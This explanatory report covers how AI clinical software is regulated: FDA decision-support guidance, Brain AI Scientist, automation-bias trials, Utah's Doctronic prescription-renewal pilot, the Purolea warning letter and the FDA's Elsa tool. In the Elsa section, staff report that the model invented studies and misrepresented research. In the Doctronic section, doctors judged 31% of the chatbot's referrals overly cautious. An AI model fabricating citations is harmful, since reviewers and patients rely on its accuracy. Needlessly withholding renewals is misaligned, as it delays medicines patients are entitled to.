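The most important change concerns single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, developers seemed to need to provide a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the applicable requirements in such cases, a policy called enforcement discretion. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

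Such software still fails a criterion for non-device status, but the FDA is choosing not to act on it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes the software as non-device, which isn't quite what the agency decided. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later, and they don't see why it didn't broaden its reading of the criterion instead.

The guidance gives developers no method for deciding whether only one option is clinically appropriate, as both the law firm Covington and the National Law Review noted. The exception is easiest to use where clinical guidelines are settled. It is poorly suited to new AI-generated hypotheses because a patient who might receive an untested treatment usually has at least one established alternative.

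A similar, narrow exception covers risk scores. The FDA won't enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will enforce them if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours or also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. Gonzalez and Newberger ask where the boundary lies between 24 hours and the indefinite future, which the guidance doesn't specify.

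The FDA moved urgency from one criterion to another, with little practical effect. In a webinar for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that urgency no longer counts under the recommendations criterion but still counts when the agency asks whether a doctor has a real chance to review the advice. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people lack time to consider other information. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. The separation isn't complete, because some of the FDA's examples still cite urgency alongside both criteria.

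Patient-facing software didn't gain an exemption because the law's exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. Earlier drafts proposed enforcement discretion for some of these products, but the final versions dropped it. Covington notes that this leaves symptom checkers and health chatbots without new rules. Other FDA policies may still exempt individual low-risk products, and the agency planned to revise one of those policies, on mobile medical apps, in fiscal year 2026.

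Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. The objection is fair because enforcement discretion removes the FDA's check on validation as well as the paperwork.

### The same drug claim, in general and for one patient

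Vorinostat, a cancer drug, reduced scarring in liver organoids. Suppose an AI system shows researchers the claim that the drug may treat liver fibrosis, or includes that claim in a searchable reference.

Software that generates hypotheses for research rather than for a specific patient's care is very probably not a device, so the four decision-support criteria hardly matter. Software must have a medical purpose to be a device. The FDA excludes electronic textbooks, copies of journal articles and libraries of disease descriptions from the definition when their makers don't intend them to help assess a specific patient. A newly generated hypothesis differs from this reference material, but its purpose is similar.

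The answer could change with how a company sells the product. If it advertises the same search tool to liver specialists as a way to choose treatments, it will struggle to argue that the tool is only a reference. The guidance also doesn't settle how the FDA would treat a general chatbot when doctors type in a patient's details but its maker never offered it for this use.

Now suppose the software opens a named patient's record, finds a diagnosis of liver fibrosis and displays a suggestion that the doctor consider vorinostat. The sentence about the drug is the same, but it is now meant to influence one person's treatment, so all four criteria apply.

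The software meets the inputs criterion if it takes the diagnosis from a pathologist's report, but not if it analyzes the biopsy slide itself. Liver fibrosis develops slowly, so the doctor would normally have time to review the software's suggestion.

The information criterion is the hardest to judge. The FDA's examples include software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics. The organoid study appeared in a journal, so a program that simply retrieved it would have a good case for meeting the criterion. But the FDA also expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of patient information to care, and it expects similar support for other medical information. An effect in organoids is weak support for treating a person. The guidance's examples of drug recommendations mostly involve approved treatments, and one requires the recommendation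 to be consistent with the drug's FDA-approved labelling, which a recommendation of vorinostat for fibrosis would not be.

The software could list vorinostat as one of several options, labelled as experimental. If it recommended only vorinostat, it would probably fall outside the enforcement discretion, because it would be hard to show that an unproven use was the only appropriate choice.

If the software disclosed that its evidence for vorinostat came from organoids, a specialist could judge that evidence within minutes. The disclosure would satisfy much of the independent-review criterion, but the specialist would also need to know how the system chose the drug and what contrary evidence its search had missed.

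| | General claim | Claim for a named patient | Brain AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Not reached | Meets it if the software uses written findings | Fails, because it analyses brain scans |
| Information | Not reached | Doubtful | Fails |
| Recommendations | Not reached | Meets it as one option among several | Arguable |
| Independent review | Not reached | Depends on what the doctor sees | Doubtful |
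| Likely status | Not a device | Uncertain | Device, if offered for patient care |

The guidance doesn't cover the duties of drug companies that distribute such software. A company that sold vorinostat and also supplied the program would face separate rules on how it may describe its drug.

### Brain AI Scientist

*Brain AI Scientist* (Zhao, Gu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that proposes treatments for individual psychiatric patients. The system uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, to look for networks of brain regions whose activity is less closely coordinated than in healthy people. It combines these findings with the patient's age, diagnosis, test scores and medication to generate hypotheses about affected regions, biological markers and treatments.

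The main example is a ten-year-old boy with autism. The system found reduced connectivity in two networks involved in attention and control and generated 37 hypotheses about the regions responsible. It kept 26 after what Zhao and colleagues call verification. It then used these to derive 65 proposed biomarkers, supported by 90 different papers.

To verify each hypothesis, another AI agent searches the literature and classes the hypothesis as reliable, unreliable or insufficiently supported. If support is insufficient, the agent writes a new query and tries again, up to three times. This can remove invented claims, but repeated searches also make the agent more likely to find a paper that supports a weak idea. And a paper about a group of autistic people doesn't show that its finding explains this boy's symptoms.

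The treatment plan included neurofeedback, in which a patient sees a measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it. One version uses fMRI, and another uses a video game with scalp electrodes. The plan ranks treatments in tiers, and the top tier is headed "Preferred options that can be started now". The system was supposed to link each treatment to evidence from the patient, but in the table that matches treatments to biomarkers, the entry for patient-specific evidence is "Not specified; requires clinician review" for both versions of neurofeedback.

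Zhao and colleagues describe the outputs as testable hypotheses for clinicians to consider, not autonomous treatment recommendations. That describes the evidence well, but it wouldn't exempt the software from device law. The FDA's closest example is a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. The agency won't enforce device rules for that program. If the program also analyses positron emission tomography (PET) brain scans, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee, even though the professional still makes the decision.

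It is less clear whether the software meets the remaining criteria. A ranked set of treatments looks like the lists the FDA accepts, but a plan with treatment parameters and a "start now" label resembles a directive. The reports link each conclusion to its sources, which helps psychiatrists review the conclusions. But few psychiatrists could check the image processing, or judge 65 biomarkers in a normal appointment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a traceable conclusion may still be wrong.

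A developer might try to avoid the inputs problem by splitting the system in two. An FDA-authorised program would analyse the scan, and a radiologist would write a report. Separate software would then recommend treatments from the written findings, which the FDA generally accepts as input. But this software would probably still fail the information criterion, because reduced connectivity isn't an accepted basis for choosing an autism treatment. Zhao and colleagues write that fMRI biomarkers rarely inform routine care, and their system scored every biomarker study in the boy's case zero for clinical application.

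The published evaluation of Brain AI Scientist wouldn't establish that the system helps patients. It covered 17 people from a public research dataset, all chosen because their scans showed detectable abnormalities. Zhao and colleagues compared the system's reports with those of GPT-3.5, a much older language model, using a scoring system they had developed. An AI agent, a text-similarity model and a keyword count produced the scores, and Brain AI Scientist did best overall on each. The scores measure whether a report looks well supported and specific. No patient received a treatment as part of the comparison, and Zhao and colleagues call for prospective clinical validation.

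### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

Congress assumed that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely primarily on it. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by deliberately giving doctors incorrect AI advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Everyone saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced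 the model.

| Help given | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have exposed the biased model. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The result shows that displaying a reason isn't enough, but it doesn't show that better explanations would fail, because highlighted pixels are a poor substitute for the study reports and plain-language descriptions that the FDA asks for.

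By a rough calculation from these figures, clinicians would gain overall from advice without explanations only if the biased model supplied it in fewer than about one case in five, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is 20%. With explanations, the limit rises to about one in three. Judging whether a program is worth using therefore requires knowing how often it goes wrong, but the FDA doesn't ask for this information about non-device software.

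Training may not solve the problem either. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with correct advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole adjusted gap came from those three cases, accuracy on them was about 28 points lower.

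Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That criticism is fair, but these two trials support the concern much better. They also suggest that the FDA's focus on urgency is too narrow, because the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and were still misled.

Good advice does help in other experiments. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomised 92 doctors to use GPT-4 or only conventional resources on written cases about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) but spent longer on each case.

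An earlier trial by many of the same researchers, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found that GPT-4 was of almost no benefit to doctors making diagnoses. Among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors can therefore fail at independent review by ignoring correct advice as well as by accepting wrong advice.

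All four of these trials used written cases, so mistakes couldn't hurt anyone and doctors couldn't examine patients or order tests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on real care at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain that worked with OpenAI. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with access to an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't show that patients felt better afterwards, and the developers had an interest in a good result.

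The Kenyan tool checked what clinicians had already written and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians who have already reached a conclusion can compare it with the advice, which may make independent review easier. The study didn't test this explanation, but an inexpensive trial could by showing the same advice to some doctors before they decide and to others afterwards.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

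The January 2026 guidance doesn't mention AI, even though the FDA announced it as a step for AI innovation. Covington says this leaves makers of medical chatbots for clinicians uncertain how to meet the criteria.

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It begins with the difficulty of testing them. Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. A program that measures a tumour takes a scan and returns a number, while a chatbot might receive any question in any wording and answer differently each time.

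The paper asks 26 questions in five areas. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the areas as risk, testing before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves).

The paper suggests two scales for rating risk. One measures how strongly the software directs its user, or whether it takes the action itself, and the other measures how serious an incorrect output would be. These closely resemble influence and consequence in the FDA's framework for drug applications. They are also more flexible than the four criteria, under which software either is or isn't a device. A suggestion of neurofeedback would rank below a suggestion to change a child's medication on these scales, and software that renewed a prescription itself would rank above both on the first scale.

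The FDA suggests assessing the competence of generative AI medical devices before sale, somewhat as an examiner assesses a trainee. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes an assessment that combines benchmark tests without patients and clinical confirmation. Clinical confirmation is essential because good benchmark results, such as Brain AI Scientist's, don't show that a system helps patients.

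Many medical products will run on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. The FDA asks whether a model's developer could submit one file about the model for the agency to consult when reviewing those products. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The same principle applies to a context of use.

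Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper proposes no policy and doesn't address whether its ideas would fit the agency's existing legal powers. If they didn't, Congress would have to change the law. Covington (2026) calls the risk framework a useful starting point that leaves many important questions open. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

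The discussion paper concerns software that is already a device. It wouldn't by itself extend the new tests to non-device programs whose accuracy the FDA doesn't check, including language models that meet all four criteria.

### How the EU draws the line

European law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose for individual patients is usually a medical device. If it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body then has to assess it before sale.

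US and EU law can treat drug-interaction alerts differently. The FDA lists them as non-device software if they meet the independent-review criterion. In a 2017 case brought by Philips France and the trade group Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software using a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses was a medical device.

The general claim about vorinostat would probably fall outside both the US and European systems. The claim for a named patient would probably make the software a device in Europe, but its status in the United States is uncertain. Brain AI Scientist's treatment plans would probably also make it a device in Europe if someone offered them for patient care. The European approach subjects more software to outside assessment, but it delays some simple and useful tools. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the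 device rules, including how they classify software.

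## How Utah let software renew prescriptions

Brain AI Scientist and the tool that Penda Health tried in Kenya both leave treatment decisions to a clinician. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that could end with software making the decision. In the pilot, an AI chatbot run by the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors will review less of its work at each stage, until most renewals go to a pharmacy without a doctor seeing them first.

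The pilot has moved more slowly than its publicity suggested. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. So for now the chatbot supports doctors' decisions, and Utah has agreed to a plan to let it renew prescriptions on its own.

### The waiver

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend rules so that a company can test an AI product. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

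The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The Division promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. It also relaxed some telehealth rules. It won't discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of someone who never considered the case.

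The waiver doesn't stop injured patients from suing Doctronic. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician. But Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. Slides from the State of Utah list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

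Doctronic must send the Office monthly figures on renewals, refusals, complaints and agreement with doctors. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. But it may not learn of every harm, because a patient who has a serious bleed may go to a hospital where the staff don't know about Doctronic.

The agreement was due to end after 12 months, in late October 2026, but the Office could extend it once, by up to another 12 months. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list.

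### From request to pharmacy

The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure. It excluded controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

A renewal involves six steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
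2. The patient uploads a photograph of the bottle or label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.
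6. The pharmacy receives an approved renewal labelled as coming from an AI system.

The software must refer a case if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The Office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but these are hard to separate from other drugs. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the same memorandum names it as a drug for which kidney tests matter. The Office also wants current laboratory results on file before the software renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

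### What staged review can establish

The agreement has three phases. The last column of the table assumes one renewal per patient and no serious errors in any reviewed case.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 12 per 1,000 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 2.4 per 1,000, counting both phases |
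| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that 250 independent cases contain none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so a first phase with no serious errors would rule out only rates above about 12 per 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even after 1,250 cases with no serious errors, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year might still make 240 serious errors annually.

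These limits also hold only if doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after phase one doubles to 24 per 1,000. Also, 250 patients are too few to test 192 drugs properly. A drug that accounts for one request in 200 has a 29% chance of not appearing among the first 250.

From the start of phase two, the software has the authority to renew prescriptions, and a doctor's review can no longer stop a bad renewal from reaching the pharmacy. The sooner that review happens, the more it can protect the patient. In phase three, doctors won't see most errors. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes two serious errors. A random 5% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can reveal a large decline in performance, but it is a poor way to find rare errors.

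The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often its AI agrees with doctors, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. By contrast, Legion Health, which runs another Utah pilot that uses AI to renew prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Office.

Accounts of the phases also differ. Becker's describes a first phase of 250 prescriptions for each class of medication, which would be a much stronger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase that checks only 10% of cases. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since October 2025.

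### What the first results measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the software's recommendations. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

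The 97% figure is generous because the second doctors apparently saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% standard, although Legion may have to count agreement differently.

The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 69% of the clinical referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, a program that approved every request would have matched the first doctor's decision about 74% of the time. Doctronic's software matched it about 85% of the time, which is better, but by less than a reader might infer from the 91% figure.

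A more useful measure is the share of doubtful requests that the software catches. By the same rough calculation, it referred about 75% of the requests that the first doctor would not have renewed straight away. If the second doctor's opinion settles the disputed cases, the share rises to about 90%. Most of the missed cases were probably not dangerous, since Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in its analyses of disagreements.

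According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for routine judgement, but it doesn't show that either the doctors or the software were right. The reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the patient doesn't know, both the software and the doctor might approve a drug that has become harmful, and the case would count as agreement.

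To learn whether patients benefit, researchers would have to follow them. They could randomly offer some patients AI renewals and others the usual route, then compare missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions. After about three months, the Office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, which is reassuring about the software and doctors working together. But because doctors were approving every renewal, this record can't show how safe the software would be alone.

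Doctronic told Utah that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's best-known figure, but it comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote, and the cases were not prescription renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the cases, so either different diagnoses often led to the same treatment or the test for matching plans was lenient. The study doesn't support co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

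Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because doctors had found it too cautious. The change might help patients who need their medicine, but it would weaken the evidence from the earlier reviews. The EMA accepted AIM-NASH only as locked software for a similar reason. Utah has started an independent evaluation, which will be most useful if it tests the version that will work without prior approval.

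### The case for the pilot

People who run out of a medicine may go without it for weeks while they wait for an appointment. The Office cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. In Utah, 22% of adults have no regular primary-care provider. Doctronic renews prescriptions in minutes, at any hour, for $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors.

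The national estimates show how serious the problem is, but they don't measure how much of it the chatbot could solve. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal won't help them much.

The Office argues more persuasively that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with limited review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have a patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that some existing services don't meet.

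But the Office concedes that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Changes in test results over time also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. As a compromise, the Office requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or have a free telehealth visit, but patients can decline both.

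### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

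The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was reviewing every decision. This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, when doctors will review decisions after the prescription or not at all. The better reply is that the chatbot asks about side effects and interactions at every renewal, which a busy doctor may not do. The pilot has not yet shown whether the chatbot asks well enough.

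Pharmacists raise more specific objections, including that the software can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). Pharmacists still handle each renewal and can send it to a doctor, but this safeguard depends on whether they have time to check.

Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards also questioned particular drugs. In response, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. These changes show why the licensing board should have seen the list before launch. The Office has since formed a working group with the board. Nolla Health, which began a later pilot in October, met the board before its approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

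### The unresolved federal question

States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, and software that prescribes could fall under both. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think it has become a device, and that the executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The federal exclusion for decision-support software offers Doctronic little help, because it covers recommendations to health professionals, not software that authorises a drug itself.

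The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. That leaves Doctronic free to operate for now, but Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency could still require authorisation.

Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would give AI prescribers firmer legal standing but require a federal review that Utah's waiver doesn't. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends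 in January 2027.

### Why a renewal is not a new hypothesis

By the time a request reaches Doctronic's software, a clinician has diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken the drug for some time. Most requests should therefore be approved, and the software mainly has to find the exceptions. Most AI-generated hypotheses, by contrast, may be false.

This difference affects how reliable an approval is, even when the error rates are the same. Suppose 95% of renewal requests were suitable, and software approved 80% of the suitable ones and 10% of the unsuitable ones, the same rates as the laboratory assay described earlier. More than 99% of its approvals would be correct, compared with 14% for the assay.

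A mistaken renewal lasts at most 90 days before someone has to request another, although a serious bleed can happen within that time. A track record also accumulates much faster for renewals than for drug proposals.

Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals, because its software chooses a first prescription for acne from photographs and a medical history. The patient may never have used the drug, but the pilot covers only eight topical medicines for a familiar condition. Doctors will review prescriptions before they go out for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400.

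Neither pilot lets software try an unproven treatment. Completing 1,250 renewals without a serious error would not justify letting Doctronic's software prescribe vorinostat for liver fibrosis, because renewals don't test whether a drug works for a new use.

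## What went wrong when AI output was not checked

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents. It had no check comparable to the one in the first phase of Utah's pilot, where a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The FDA inspected the factory in October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026.

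### The warning letter to Purolea

Many of the violations in the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) have no stated connection with AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building. The company sold products without testing them for harmful microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit, which was responsible for approving procedures and releasing batches, had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company claimed that two of its products relieved shingles and genital herpes, but the FDA had approved neither product.

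The company told inspectors it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. It had used them to produce drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how staff should make each batch. Inspectors pointed out that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields products that meet their specifications. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

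The FDA cited an existing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The missing process validation violated a separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100. Neither rule mentions AI, so a procedure drafted by software needs the same approval as one drafted by an employee.

Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but the FDA still asked how it would verify the products that remained on sale. The agency also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation if it resumed production. If the company then uses AI for manufacturing documents, every output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit.

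### What the reviewer has to find

According to the letter, a reviewer should confirm that AI-generated documents are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. Compliance is harder to check because a document can omit something the rules require, which was the known error at Purolea. A reviewer could confirm that every sentence in a procedure is correct and still not notice that process validation is missing. To find the gap, the reviewer needs a list of legal requirements taken from the regulations or from an expert, not from the AI agent that wrote the draft.

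A human signature alone would not have helped Purolea. If nobody there knew about process validation, the owner could have read every page carefully and signed it without noticing that validation was missing. The FDA's demand for an "authorized" reviewer works only if the company authorises someone who knows the rules.

In the letter, the FDA doesn't ask Purolea to test the AI agent itself. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) connects the letter with the FDA's draft credibility framework for AI, and concludes that companies must validate AI for such uses and keep the validation documents in their quality records. That is sensible, because a reviewer who knows how often a tool omits requirements can judge how carefully to check its output. But the letter requires a person to clear every output, however well the tool performs.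 The extra work seems reasonable for manufacturing procedures, because a company writes a procedure once and may follow it for hundreds of batches.

### How much one letter shows

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the Purolea letter as only the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, although the agency sends hundreds of warning letters a year. The earlier ones concerned whether AI products were themselves medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). This is consistent with Hubmayr's claim in *What You’re Not Told by AI* that the Purolea letter is the first to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing.

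Four letters are weak evidence of how often AI causes errors in factories. The FDA learned about Purolea's AI agents because the company mentioned them, and a company that didn't mention its use of AI might receive an ordinary letter about bad procedures. Purolea's case could also make AI look more harmful than it was. An owner who had never heard of process validation might have missed it with a downloaded template too, and software didn't cause the insect problem. The agents may mostly have given the company unjustified confidence that it was complying.

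The letter doesn't ban the use of AI, and an attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said it doesn't mean the FDA is against AI. The agency had already been using language models in its own work for some time.

### Elsa and the FDA's agents

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a language model that lets staff work with internal documents on a secure government system. The FDA said at the launch that employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols. Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, an earlier tool in the drug centre. According to PharmaVoice, the developers added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a trusted set of documents and the model then answers from them. A reviewer can ask for a summary of companies' comments on a proposal or the history of a drug's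 submissions over many years.

In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents for uses including meeting management, reviews of products before sale, checks on those reviews, and inspections. It also reported that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) released Elsa 4.0, which lets employees build their own agents, and began connecting Elsa to HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 sources of application and submission data.

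Some of these uses affect what people at the agency look at. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI helps identify low-risk factories for one-day inspections. If the software wrongly rates a dirty factory as low-risk, inspectors will spend less time there and be less likely to discover the mistake. The FDA could measure how often this happens by fully inspecting a random sample of the factories rated low-risk.

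Employees reported errors within days of Elsa's launch. One person told RAPS (2025) that they had probably seen fewer inaccuracies than others because they worked from documents they had uploaded, and blamed the errors on the model's training data, which ended in April 2024. Old training data could explain why a model misses a recent study, but not why it would cite a study that never existed.

In July 2025, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies and misrepresented real research. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, then the chief AI officer, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could invent things. The employees' accounts don't show how often this happened or whether an invented study ever influenced a decision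 about a drug. Makary's reply is still weak, because making Elsa optional doesn't protect a company or patient whose reviewer chooses to use it.

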